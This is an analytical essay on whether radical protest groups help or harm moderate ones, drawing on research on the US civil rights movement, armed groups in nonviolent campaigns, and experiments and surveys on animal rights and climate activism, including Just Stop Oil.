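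Other scholars think the NAACP was poor and made a sensible bargain. They trace its interest in schools to studies of education funding by W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited its magazine. Francis replies that a Garland grant had paid for those studies, that Du Bois was by then losing faith in integrated schools, and that the new plan left the magazine out. The letters are good evidence that the funder changed the NAACP's agenda, but weaker evidence that the country got less reform as a result. Chin, who largely agrees with Francis, doubts that any anti-lynching law could have passed in the conservative 1920s. The redirected money also helped to end legal school segregation.

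No radical flank drove this episode, which came decades before the one Haines studied, and the Garland Fund's directors were in many ways further left than the NAACP. But the case shows that a rise in a group's income doesn't necessarily advance its goals. Something similar may have happened in the period Haines studied. The writer Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation used its grants to turn CORE from Black Power towards Black capitalism. If so, one of the groups at the radical end of Haines's list was gaining foundation money while losing part of its programme.

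### Four laws and a crisis

Haines also argued that radicals helped moderates win legislation, which was closer to the movement's goals than income was. He pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965, and the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, which set up much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Congress passed them during a racial crisis, when many Black Americans seemed to have lost patience with gradual, legal methods. Yet the laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. Haines inferred that officials faced with both moderate and radical demands had chosen the moderate ones.

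These laws are hard to explain without the protests. According to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), nothing in 1959 suggested that Congress would pass a strong civil rights law. Southern senators controlled the key committees, where bills usually died without a vote, and amendments had gutted the Civil Rights Act of 1957. In December 1962, about 5 per cent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem, but by mid-1963, after the Birmingham protests, 48 per cent did.

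It is hard to say which radicals deserve the credit. According to Morgan, Haines presented the laws as responses to actual and threatened violence by groups such as the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers. But the Panthers were founded in October 1966, more than a year after the last of the four laws passed. The Watts riot in Los Angeles began on 11 August 1965, five days after Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. Officials had some reason to fear violence earlier, since crowds in Birmingham fought the police in May 1963 after segregationists set off bombs there. Still, the laws' timing fits nonviolent direct action by the SCLC, CORE and SNCC much better than armed militancy.

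The choice between moderate and radical demands was also less clear than Haines's argument suggests. When SNCC and the SCLC marched at Selma in 1965, they shared the NAACP's goal of securing the vote for Black southerners and differed from it mainly in tactics. Selma still shows a positive radical flank effect, because the marchers helped moderates win a concession, but officials did not have to reject a more extreme demand to grant it.

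Evidence on government spending under these laws points the same way. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) reports research by three social scientists, who found that counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50 per cent more War on Poverty spending than those without one, and that spending rose with the level of activity. However, active counties may have been better at applying for grants, and the comparison concerns the movement as a whole, not its radical wing.

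A wider study by the sociologist William Gamson gives the flank argument less support. Gamson examined 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and, as Chenoweth and Schock report, found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were pursuing the same general interests. His groups predate television, which carried the Birmingham protests into homes across the country, so his result does not settle what happened in 1963. But it suggests that the civil rights laws may be an unusual case.

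### Riots and white voters

On 4 April 1968 an assassin killed King, and riots broke out in more than a hundred places. A civil rights bill had died in the Senate in 1966, but a week after King's death Congress passed another Civil Rights Act. It banned discrimination in much of the housing market and also contained an anti-riot measure that conservatives wanted. Grief over King's death and fear of further riots could each have moved votes, so it is impossible to tell from this law alone whether violence helped.

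The political scientist Omar Wasow looked for the effect of violence in election results. In a study published in 2020, he compared the Democratic share of the vote across American counties in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. In Science News' *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, he explains that the main models compare each county with itself over time. In simplified form the model is

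*V* = *bP* + *cL* + controls + *a*

where *V* is the Democratic share in a county, *P* is 1 if a Black-led protest took place nearby and 0 if not, *L* is the Democratic share at the previous election, and *a* is a constant for each county that absorbs whatever about it does not change. The number of interest is *b*, the shift in the vote that goes with a protest. "Nearby" means within 100 miles and during the two years before the election. Wasow estimated the model separately for nonviolent and violent protests. For some of the tests he used only counties that were at least 90 per cent white, so that the results would mostly reflect white voters.

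Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the data and counties used. The Democrats were by then the party of civil rights, so Wasow treats these shifts as gains and losses for the cause.

Places with riots might have been turning against the Democrats anyway, so Wasow used rainfall in the week after King's death to estimate the riots' effect. Rain keeps people indoors, and there is no obvious reason it would change how they vote seven months later. If dry places had more riots and then moved away from the Democrats, the riots are the likely cause. This method gave an estimated Democratic loss of 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rainfall in the days before the assassination, or later in April when few riots took place, had no clear connection with the vote, as one would expect if the riots were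 responsible.

Wasow also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the assassination or the 137 violent protests that followed it. He moved about two percentage points from Richard Nixon to the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, in each county near a riot. Humphrey won about 75 per cent of the simulations. In the most common result, he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio.

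The direction of these findings is more reliable than their size. The rainfall method gives an effect roughly three to five times as large as a direct comparison of counties, which puts the loss at 1.6 to 1.8 points. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so thousands of counties provide far fewer than thousands of independent tests. The simulation uses an effect near the lower estimates, which is sensible, but it assumes that every lost Democratic vote went to Nixon and that King's survival would have changed nothing except the riots. It shows only that the riots could have decided a close election.

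Newspaper coverage is a plausible reason why peaceful and violent protests had different effects. Wasow collected almost 275,000 front-page headlines. Nonviolent protests predicted more headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights the next day, while violent ones predicted headlines and speeches about riots. Coverage followed the protesters' tactics even after he accounted for police behaviour. Newspapers still wrote about rights when police attacked peaceful marchers, but they wrote about disorder when protesters used violence, whether or not the police did too.

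None of this measures a flank effect directly. Votes for Humphrey and donations to the Urban League are different outcomes, and the same riot could have increased the donations while causing the Democrats to lose. Wasow's nonviolent protests also include sit-ins and marches by groups that Haines ranked as radical. Their results are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. Disruptive but peaceful radicals may have helped the movement in every way that the two men measured, while rioters may have raised the moderates' income but lost the movement votes.

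### Los Angeles in 1992

A later riot had the opposite effect on local voters. In April 1992 a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. The riot that followed in Los Angeles left more than 50 people dead. In a 2019 study, the political scientists Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands measured the riot's effect using a California primary election held less than five weeks after it ended.

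The ballot asked voters to approve borrowing for public schools and, separately, for universities. Voters had faced a similar pair of questions in June 1990. Enos and colleagues assumed that people connected public schools with the needs of poor Black neighbourhoods and did not connect universities with them. They then calculated

(schools 1992 − schools 1990) − (universities 1992 − universities 1990)

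where each term is the share of voters in favour. Subtracting the change for universities removes any general shift in willingness to spend on education.

Support for schools, measured in this way, rose by 4.9 percentage points in the Los Angeles basin, around the riot. It rose by an estimated 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 points among white voters. The rise was larger closer to where the riot began. In other large Californian counties, where people had seen the same events on television, the change was close to zero.

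The main reason seems to have been new voters. In the basin, 24,587 people registered in the week after the riot, compared with 5,579 the week before. Part of this was a backlog, because officials had extended the deadline due to the violence, but the surge was larger than in comparable elections. The new registrants were more likely to be Black and to register as Democrats. More than ten years later, those still on the rolls voted about as regularly as others. A survey under way during the riot found no change in Black residents' views on education spending.

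This is good evidence that a riot does not always produce a local backlash, though it rests on only two elections and on the assumption that support for schools and universities would otherwise have moved in parallel. The researchers could not check whether it had done so before 1990. Sympathy near the riot may also have come with hostility further away. The figure for all of Los Angeles County was only 0.3 points. If it weights voters the same way as the basin figure, the rest of the county must have moved against the schools.

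The two studies also cover different voters and outcomes. Wasow looked mainly at white voters choosing a president after years of repeated riots, while Enos and colleagues studied Black and white residents voting on school funding after a single riot. In SSIR en Español, Enos warns against applying the lessons of the 1960s too freely, because those riots were more destructive and happened amid much greater racial tension. The difference in voters matters to moderate groups because a local school measure can pass when its supporters turn out, but a national party has to keep voters who live far from the riot and have no tie to the people in it.

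### Armed groups beside mass campaigns

Armed groups are a more extreme kind of flank than rioters, and most of the evidence on them comes from struggles to overthrow governments or win independence. Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, 48 of which took place alongside an armed group.

| Armed group | Campaigns | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Any | 48 | 46% |
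| From within the campaign | 29 | 41% |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 53% |

Campaigns with armed groups did worse, especially if the group came from within the campaign, but there were too few campaigns to rule out chance. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the overall difference could plausibly be anywhere from 33 percentage points worse with an armed group to 4 points better. After the researchers controlled for factors such as population and the opponent's level of democracy, the estimates still suggested harm, but none was statistically significant. The finding of "no effect" is therefore compatible with considerable harm, but it makes a large average benefit unlikely.

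The difference in participation is clearer. After adjusting for the country's population, campaigns with an armed group had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed. When Chenoweth and Schock took participation into account, the estimated harm from an armed group fell from about 15 percentage points to about 3, although they had participation figures for only 80 campaigns. One would expect this drop if armed groups harm campaigns mainly by discouraging people from taking part.

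Causation could also run the other way, since activists may take up arms when a campaign fails to draw crowds. To guard against this, Chenoweth and Schock examined four campaigns in which the armed group either came first or appeared when participation was at its height. In Burma in 1988 and South Africa from 1952 to 1961, the campaigns failed and armed groups appeared to hurt them. In the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and South Africa from 1983 to 1994, the campaigns succeeded and armed groups both helped and hurt them. Four cases cannot establish an average effect, but they show that a campaign can succeed alongside an armed group without owing its success to it.

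Tompkins's 2015 reanalysis, *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used a later version of the same dataset and looked only at flanks that shared the campaign's goals. Tompkins found that mobilisation fell after repression, which supports the worry about participation, but these flanks did not necessarily reduce the campaign's progress. They may have won concessions through the threat they posed, even though their violence drove supporters away.

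These results apply only loosely to reform in a democracy. The average government in the data scored about −3 on a scale from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. Only campaigns that met all their aims counted as successes, so the civil rights movement might well count as a failure, because it won the vote but not the economic equality that many of its organisers wanted. The data include an armed group from within a campaign only if it killed at least one opponent, so the results don't cover tactics such as breaking windows or blocking roads.

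Violence may do more harm to a reform movement in a democracy, because the public is less willing to excuse it from people who can vote, sue and lobby. Chenoweth and Schock also cite earlier research that found no case of an armed revolution succeeding against a democracy. Their own data did not show armed groups doing more damage where the government was more democratic, but the sample contained few full democracies. Their finding about participation probably applies best to reform movements, which also need people to turn up and also lose families when marches are expected to turn violent.

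The American South in 1960 falls between the two settings. Black southerners lived in a democracy, but most could not vote, and local police often worked with the people who attacked them. Unlike most campaigners against a dictator, however, they had a national government that depended on voters elsewhere, and television coverage that could reach those voters.

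## Experiments on public opinion in the animal rights and climate movements

No one can observe how much white Americans would have given to the Urban League in the 1960s if the Black Panthers had not existed. Researchers can test a similar question on a small scale with an experiment. They randomly assign people to read about either a radical group or a milder one, then ask everyone about the same moderate group. If the average answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the reading. These experiments are less realistic, however, because the groups are usually invented and people answer within minutes of hearing about them.

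### What extreme tactics cost the people who use them

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, who named the activist's dilemma, ran six experiments on "extreme" protest, meaning protest that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both (*The activist's dilemma*, 2020). According to the psychology site Psyciencia, 3,399 people took part. They read about protesters who used either extreme methods, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, or milder ones. Extreme methods lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five.

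People's own politics made little difference. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer is a professor, reports that conservatives cooled towards anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals cooled towards anti-Trump protesters who stopped carloads of his supporters from reaching a campaign event. Feinberg and colleagues argue that observers see such acts as immoral, so they feel less emotional connection with the activists and identify with them less. Participants' answers in the last three experiments fit that sequence.

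Activists, by contrast, seem to expect extreme action to win public support. That was the belief among 121 activists in a pilot study, all but seven of whom were at least somewhat willing to take such action. The sample is too small to show how common the belief is, but the finding is a reason to be wary of activists' own impressions of how the public received a protest.

Willer allows for exceptions. People may forgive extreme methods against a dictatorship, and the civil rights marchers won broad support even though they were highly disruptive in their day. These experiments did not test what happens to a moderate group. Willer and Feinberg took up that question with the sociologist Brent Simpson.

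### The same moderate group in different company

Simpson and colleagues had each participant read descriptions of two organisations. One description had four versions, but everyone read the same description of the other organisation, a moderate group.

The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants from an online panel, drawn equally from Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each participant first read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of an activist group. Each description combined one of two sets of aims with one of two sets of tactics. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or a complete end to the human use of animals for food and other products. In the versions with moderate tactics, its activists held peaceful marches and teach-ins. In the versions with radical tactics, they blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers'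 offices, and threw the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals over streets and delivery trucks. Some also advocated violence against farmers.

After rating that group, all participants read about People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing, chanting and speeches about how farm animals live. They then said how radical it seemed and how much they identified with and supported it.

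The climate experiment followed the same steps with 1,656 people. A group called Climate Action Today wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within a year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The unchanged group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, organised petitions and peaceful demonstrations, and trained local people to manage natural resources. Before collecting the data, the researchers publicly registered their plan, with predictions of both a positive and a negative effect.

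The table shows how people rated the unchanged moderate group. The last column gives each difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary, so that results on different scales can be compared. For support in the animal experiment, this is (5.25 − 5.01) / 1.70 = 0.14.

| Rating of the moderate group | Other group radical in tactics | Other group moderate in tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
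|---|---|---|---|
| Animal experiment (scale of 1 to 7) | | | |
| How radical its tactics seem | 2.15 | 2.28 | −0.12 |
| Identification | 4.44 | 4.09 | 0.19 |
| Support | 5.25 | 5.01 | 0.14 |
| Climate experiment (100-point scale) | | | |
| How radical its tactics seem | 14.94 | 19.14 | −0.21 |
| Identification | 59.02 | 53.78 | 0.17 |
| Support | 73.15 | 69.31 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to act for it | 53.13 | 48.88 | 0.13 |

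All the differences are in the direction that the contrast theory predicts, and none is likely to be due to chance, but they are small. With a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a randomly chosen person who read about moderate tactics about 54 per cent of the time. If the radicals made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent.

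The radical animal group lost three and a half times as much support by using radical tactics as the moderate group gained. Support for the radical group was 3.94 when it used moderate tactics and 2.99 when it used radical ones, a loss of about 0.49 standard deviations. Someone who cared equally about both groups would think this a bad trade, but the director of the moderate group might not, since that group gained support.

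Radical tactics did not measurably lower support for the wider cause in either experiment, such as people's willingness to eat less meat or their views on climate policy. This contrasts with the five experiments in which Feinberg and colleagues found such a loss. One possible reason is that Simpson's participants also read about a respectable group, which may have reminded them that the radicals do not represent the whole cause.

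There was weak evidence of guilt by association in the climate experiment, too. Participants who read about radical tactics also thought that the public approved more of the moderates. When the researchers controlled for that belief, radical tactics were associated with slightly lower support for the moderate group. This is only suggestive, because people may assume that others share their own opinion, but it fits the idea that contrast and assimilation can happen at once and partly cancel out.

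### Why tactics mattered and aims hardly did

The radical group's aims had almost no effect on how people saw the moderate group. In the animal experiment, more extreme aims made people identify a little more with the moderate group but did not reliably raise support for it. In the climate experiment, they changed none of the moderate group's ratings. Simpson and colleagues suspect that a group's actions influence people more than its stated aims do. A blocked road has actually happened, whereas a group writes its mission statement to make itself look good.

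The ratings of the radical group make this explanation harder to accept. When the animal group wanted to end all use of animals, support for it fell from 4.46 to 2.53, or about 1.1 standard deviations, more than twice the loss from radical tactics. People evidently took this goal seriously when they judged the group that held it, but it did not make them think better of the moderate group.

A simpler explanation is that the tactics in these experiments differed more than the aims did. In the animal rights experiment, switching from marches to blood and entrails changed ratings of how radical the tactics were by about 2.8 standard deviations, while switching aims changed ratings of how radical the aims were by only about 1.2. The corresponding figures in the climate experiment were 2.1 and 0.9. More shocking aims might also have produced a contrast effect.

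The four versions also differed in a way that the averages hide.

| Aims of the other group | Support for moderates when its tactics were moderate | Support when its tactics were radical | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (animals) | 4.90 | 5.32 | 0.42 |
| Radical (animals) | 5.12 | 5.17 | 0.05 |
| Moderate (climate) | 68.44 | 73.52 | 5.08 |
| Radical (climate) | 70.19 | 72.80 | 2.61 |

Radical tactics helped the moderates most when the two groups had similar demands. This pattern could be due to chance, since the difference between the gains was not statistically significant in either experiment. If the pattern is real, the radicals who help a moderate group most are those who share its demands and differ only in tactics. Groups that were radical in both tactics and demands still helped the moderates by about 0.16 standard deviations in each experiment, compared with a group that was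 moderate in both.

None of this gives much support to the hope that a group can make moderates more popular simply by asking politely for something drastic.

### How large is the gain?

Dasch and colleagues ran their two experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published, so the experiments are an independent test. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups. In one version both were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third a larger peaceful group appeared alongside a smaller violent one. The wording for each group stayed the same, so the researchers could compare responses to the same peaceful group when the other group was peaceful and when it was violent. They could make the same comparison for the violent group.

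The British article concerned a university that had cut back on sustainable food at its events. The peaceful group, PlanetVeg, held a demonstration and emailed staff and students. The violent group, SuperGreens, harassed people who would not sign its petition and held a demonstration at which a security guard was injured. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when it appeared with another peaceful group and 4.12 when it appeared with a violent one, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations. SuperGreens lost little support from being compared with a peaceful group.

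In the American article, campaigners wanted a ban on fracking in Uintah County. The violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. This time the effect was mostly on support for the radicals, which was 2.70 when the other group was also violent and 1.91 when it was peaceful, a drop of 0.54 standard deviations. Support for the moderates rose from 3.56 to 3.83, a gain of 0.16 standard deviations that could have been due to chance.

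In December 2025, a Stanford student repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) found that people saw the violent group as more radical, but that support for the moderates rose by only 0.03 standard deviations.

Most of the apparent disagreement among these three results disappears after accounting for the size of each study. The ranges below are rough calculations from the published averages and numbers of participants. Each range shows the true effects that would fit the result reasonably well.

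| Experiment | People compared | Moderates' gain | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animals, US | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Climate, US | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| University food, UK | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Fracking, US | 305 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| University food, US (replication) | 127 | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

The estimated gain in the American fracking study is almost identical to that of Simpson and colleagues, but the sample was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from zero. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 requires about 1,600 people. Kane chose a sample that could detect a gain of 0.50, which left only about a one in eight chance of detecting 0.14. The replication is therefore good evidence against a large effect among Americans but provides very little evidence about a small one.

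The British result differs from the others, which might reflect who took part. Its participants were mostly women and nearly half were conservative, while Kane's were half women and about a quarter conservative. PlanetVeg also seemed slightly more extreme to people beside the violent group than beside the peaceful one, even though they supported it more, which doesn't look much like a contrast effect. Perhaps they wanted to reward the group for behaving well.

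Dasch and colleagues also reran their analysis holding constant each person's rating of the other group, and found a gain for moderates and a loss for radicals in both countries. This is weaker support than it seems, because matching people on that rating makes the moderates' gain look bigger than it was. Someone who gives a violent group 3 out of 7 probably likes environmental activists more than someone who gives a peaceful group the same 3.

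### No gain in France

In the largest experiment, extreme protest did not raise support for a more moderate climate group. Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French people. They compared a control group with people who learned of one of four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Extreme protest lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme protests.

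This result is harder to dismiss than Kane's. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each of the five conditions had about 1,600, enough to detect a gain of 0.14 standard deviations more than 95% of the time. So a gain like the one in the United States was probably absent in France rather than hidden by noise.

The fall in support for policy matters as much as the lack of any gain for moderate groups. A moderate group that wants a carbon tax is worse off if fewer people back the tax, even if its own reputation is unharmed. Here, unlike in Simpson's experiments, the radicals seem to have damaged the cause without helping their allies.

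### Blockades and hostile news reports in Germany and Britain

*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found that people can dislike a protest without changing their minds about its demands. The German study used three versions of a news report about a climate protest next to the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters stood in a park beside the building in the first version and blocked the street in the second. In the third, they blocked the street and a driver tried to drag one of them away. Support for their actions averaged 8.0, 5.9 and 5.6, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 11. Support for their demands was about the same in all three versions.

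This design has an advantage over most of the others because it varies only the obstruction and keeps the place and cause fixed. The study also measured feelings towards real groups. Feelings did not change towards Fridays for Future, the school strike movement and the moderate group in this case, or towards Last Generation, whose members were known for gluing themselves to roads.

That second finding makes the first less informative. Reading about a blockade did not lower people's opinion even of the group famous for blockades, so it is very unlikely to have created a new contrast between that group and any other. Germans had seen so many of these protests by June 2023 that one more news report may not have changed their views. Of those who read about the demonstration in the park, 23 per cent later said that the protesters had blocked the street. The 1,698 participants were also volunteers,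 two-thirds of them men, and were further left than the population as a whole.

Schürmann, in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, reached a similar conclusion from two surveys and two more experiments in Germany. Peaceful demonstrations raised sympathy for the climate movement compared with a control group. Blockades and attacks on artworks reduced it, mainly among people on the left, since people on the right already had little sympathy for the movement. Neither kind of protest changed support for climate policy.

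In Britain, radical climate protest may have helped the cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment by Jarren Nylund and colleagues on 511 people whose politics matched the country's. Some read about a peaceful rally, and others read about activists who blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint. Reading about the blockade lowered support for the group responsible but raised concern about climate change and the intention to act on it.

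People's own accounts of how a protest affected them can differ from the effects measured in experiments. In an American survey, the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46 per cent said disruptive tactics lowered their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13 per cent said they raised it. Yet when the researchers reminded some respondents of such protests before asking about the climate, their beliefs did not shift. People who say a disruptive protest lowered their support may be expressing annoyance with the protesters rather than reporting a change of mind.

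Most of these experiments described protests fairly neutrally, but many newspapers do not cover blockades that way. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, tested the effect of tone with 1,907 people in Britain. Participants earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers, read a neutral or hostile report about a moderate or radical climate protest, and then decided whether to give some of their earnings to a climate charity. This is a better measure of support than most because donating meant giving up money, unlike ticking "strongly support" on a survey.

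People who read hostile reports donated slightly less, but the effect was uncertain. If the reports had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time with the planned adjustments for age, politics and other factors, and 9% of the time without them. Bechtoldt and colleagues showed each person only one report about one protest, so participants had no second protest to compare it with. In exploratory analyses, people who read a neutral report of a radical protest found it less acceptable and less effective, and people who held those views donated less.

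Actual news coverage can encourage or prevent a contrast between radical and moderate groups. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarizes research at the university by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues on German news. Reports on Last Generation focused on extremism and crime, while reports on Fridays for Future usually covered its demands. A reader of both would easily tell the groups apart. Right-wing populist outlets, however, tended to treat all climate protest as criminal, which gave their readers less reason to view Fridays for Future more favorably by comparison.

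### Why the results differ

Chamberlain and Madsen (2025) systematically reviewed the research on flank effects. According to the University of Hamburg's summary, many studies found that radicals helped moderates, some found harm, and few found no change. Harm was more likely when the radicals used violence. Counting studies this way is a useful guide to the direction of past findings but a poor guide to how large or common the benefit is. A sample of 127 gets the same weight as a sample of 8,001 if both are included, and journals tend to prefer results that show an effect.

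The experiments' results follow the severity of the radicals' tactics less closely than the review suggests. In the studies where moderates gained most clearly, radicals threw stones at cars or injured a guard. Moderates gained nothing in Berlin, where radicals only sat in a road. The tactics people find unacceptable may also vary from place to place. Meyer suggests that blocking cars in Germany may offend people as deeply as violence does elsewhere.

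The French and German results are mostly less favourable than the American and British ones, but country may not explain the difference, because the teams also studied different groups and tactics and asked different questions. Two other European findings do not fit a simple divide between countries either. A panel survey taken around Just Stop Oil's protests in Britain linked the protests to more support for moderate organisations, and an experiment in Austria, *They’re going too far*, found that moderates gained support by distancing themselves from radicals.

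The choice of comparison probably matters. Simpson and colleagues compared moderates beside a radical group with moderates beside a peaceful one, while Fuller and colleagues compared an extreme protest with a control condition. Both results could be correct if a second peaceful group makes the first seem less special. Moderates would then do better beside radicals than beside another peaceful group, but no better than they would alone.

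Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model, checked against human raters, to judge how favourable 2,376 German newspaper articles and about 225,000 reader comments were to Fridays for Future. For every ten extra articles in the previous month, the odds of a more favourable article were 20 per cent higher if those ten had covered Last Generation than if they had covered Fridays for Future. This was because repeated coverage of Fridays for Future made later articles less favourable, while coverage of Last Generation left them about the same.

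Whether that counts as a benefit depends on what the radicals would otherwise have done. If they would have joined the peaceful marches, the right comparison is with a peaceful group, and they helped the moderates slightly by staying away. If they would have stayed at home, the French comparison is more appropriate.

A short gap between reading about the radicals and reading about the moderates probably makes people more likely to contrast the two, as Simpson and colleagues warned. The order seems less important than the gap, since moderates gained support both when participants read about the radicals first, as in Simpson and colleagues' work, and when they read about the moderates first, as in Dasch and colleagues'. Neither team tested a delay of a week.

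The German comments offer some evidence of longer-term effects, though without random assignment. Mayrhofer and colleagues found clear effects within 30 days but no lasting benefit. Among readers of the left-leaning Zeit, the odds of a favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 14 per cent for every 100 articles about that group, but by only 7 per cent for every 100 about Last Generation. The researchers suggest that laboratory experiments measure a first reaction, often irritation, which may fade as people get used to a group. If so, experiments could overstate both the radicals' losses and the moderates' gains.

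Sympathy for the cause may explain some of the remaining variation. In the American fracking study, people with strong environmental views supported the moderates about half a point more when the other group was violent, while people with weak environmental views did not, although the difference between these two sets of people could be due to chance. The split was sharper in the German comments, where ten extra articles about Last Generation in a month raised the odds of a favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7 per cent in Zeit and lowered them by 5 per cent in the right-leaning Welt. People who comment on news sites are not typical readers, and Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Still, if the German pattern holds more widely, radicals help a moderate group more when it raises money from people who already agree with it than when it has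 to persuade conservatives.

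## Just Stop Oil and other environmental campaigns

Outside the laboratory, people may hear about the same protest group for years, mostly from newspapers and politicians who have their own reasons to praise or attack it. Just Stop Oil, a small British group, protested from 2022 to 2025 to make the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Its members blocked roads, invaded a tennis court at Wimbledon and threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Most of the public disliked the group, but we can't tell from that whether the dislike spread to other environmental groups. Some older environmental campaigns suggest that radicals can also affect governments and companies without changing public opinion.

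### The M25 blockade and Friends of the Earth

The research organisation Social Change Lab knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would spend the week of 7 November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above the traffic. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Friends of the Earth served as the moderate group. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published the results in a journal article in 2024.

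The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. This rise may not have been due to Just Stop Oil, because the United Nations climate summit COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and also put climate change in the news. The researchers therefore checked whether people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also warmed to Friends of the Earth. Each one-point rise in awareness went with a rise of 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points in identification with it. Links this strong would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

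However, the link is too weak to explain the whole rise. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so even if the link is entirely causal, the blockade added only about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) to average support. That is roughly a third of the 0.06-point gain. The true share could be larger, since careless answers about awareness would make the link look weaker than it is.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment because there was no control group. The whole country could hear about the blockade, so nobody knows how opinion of Friends of the Earth would have changed without it. Someone who followed the summit closely may have seen more news about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth for unrelated reasons. Social Change Lab points out that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies, although one would expect it to be if interest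 in the summit explained the results. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, since news about campaigners could make people like campaigners more without changing their views on policy.

It is also unclear what the awareness question measured. The share of people who said they had heard of Just Stop Oil rose from 87 per cent before the blockade to 92 per cent afterwards, but around 60 per cent also claimed to have heard of organisations that the researchers had made up. Some people evidently like to seem well informed, and they may also like to say they support an environmental charity. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of a lasting habit of that kind, but not the influence of the survey itself. The questions described a radical group and a moderate one back to back, which may have encouraged people to contrast the two, as they do in experiments.

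The researchers detected no gain for the cause. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose became slightly less supportive of climate policies, but chance could easily explain the difference. There were also signs of polarisation, as greater awareness was linked to lower policy support among people who felt little in common with Friends of the Earth and to higher support among those who felt close to it. Friends of the Earth gained goodwill, but greater awareness was not linked to more willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for the group.

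An earlier campaign had somewhat different results. In April 2022 Just Stop Oil blocked oil depots, and Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys before and during the protests, each of about 2,000 people. Support for climate policies did not fall, although only 18.1 per cent of people supported the protests by the last survey, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). The campaign did appear to make people more willing to act. Perhaps people find it fairer to disrupt an oil company than to disrupt drivers, but the depot protests also involved more people, so the choice of target may not be the reason.

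Friends of the Earth is moderate only in comparison with Just Stop Oil. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Shades of Green* places it with Greenpeace among the "dark green" groups, which seek radical social change, often by confronting companies. A charity that works closely with business might have gained more from being compared with Just Stop Oil, or it might have seemed too different for people to compare them.

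### Was Just Stop Oil counterproductive?

Critics often called Just Stop Oil counterproductive without saying what it had harmed. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) distinguish four possible harms, two concerning the group's demand and two concerning the wider movement. The table gives their questions and verdicts. "Net zero" there means cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions until it adds no more to the atmosphere than it removes.

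| | Demand | Social movement |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Did the public turn against net zero policies? No | Did the public turn against climate activism? Uncertain |
| Public policy | Did the group harm net zero policy? No | Did it increase repression of protest? Possibly, or somewhat |

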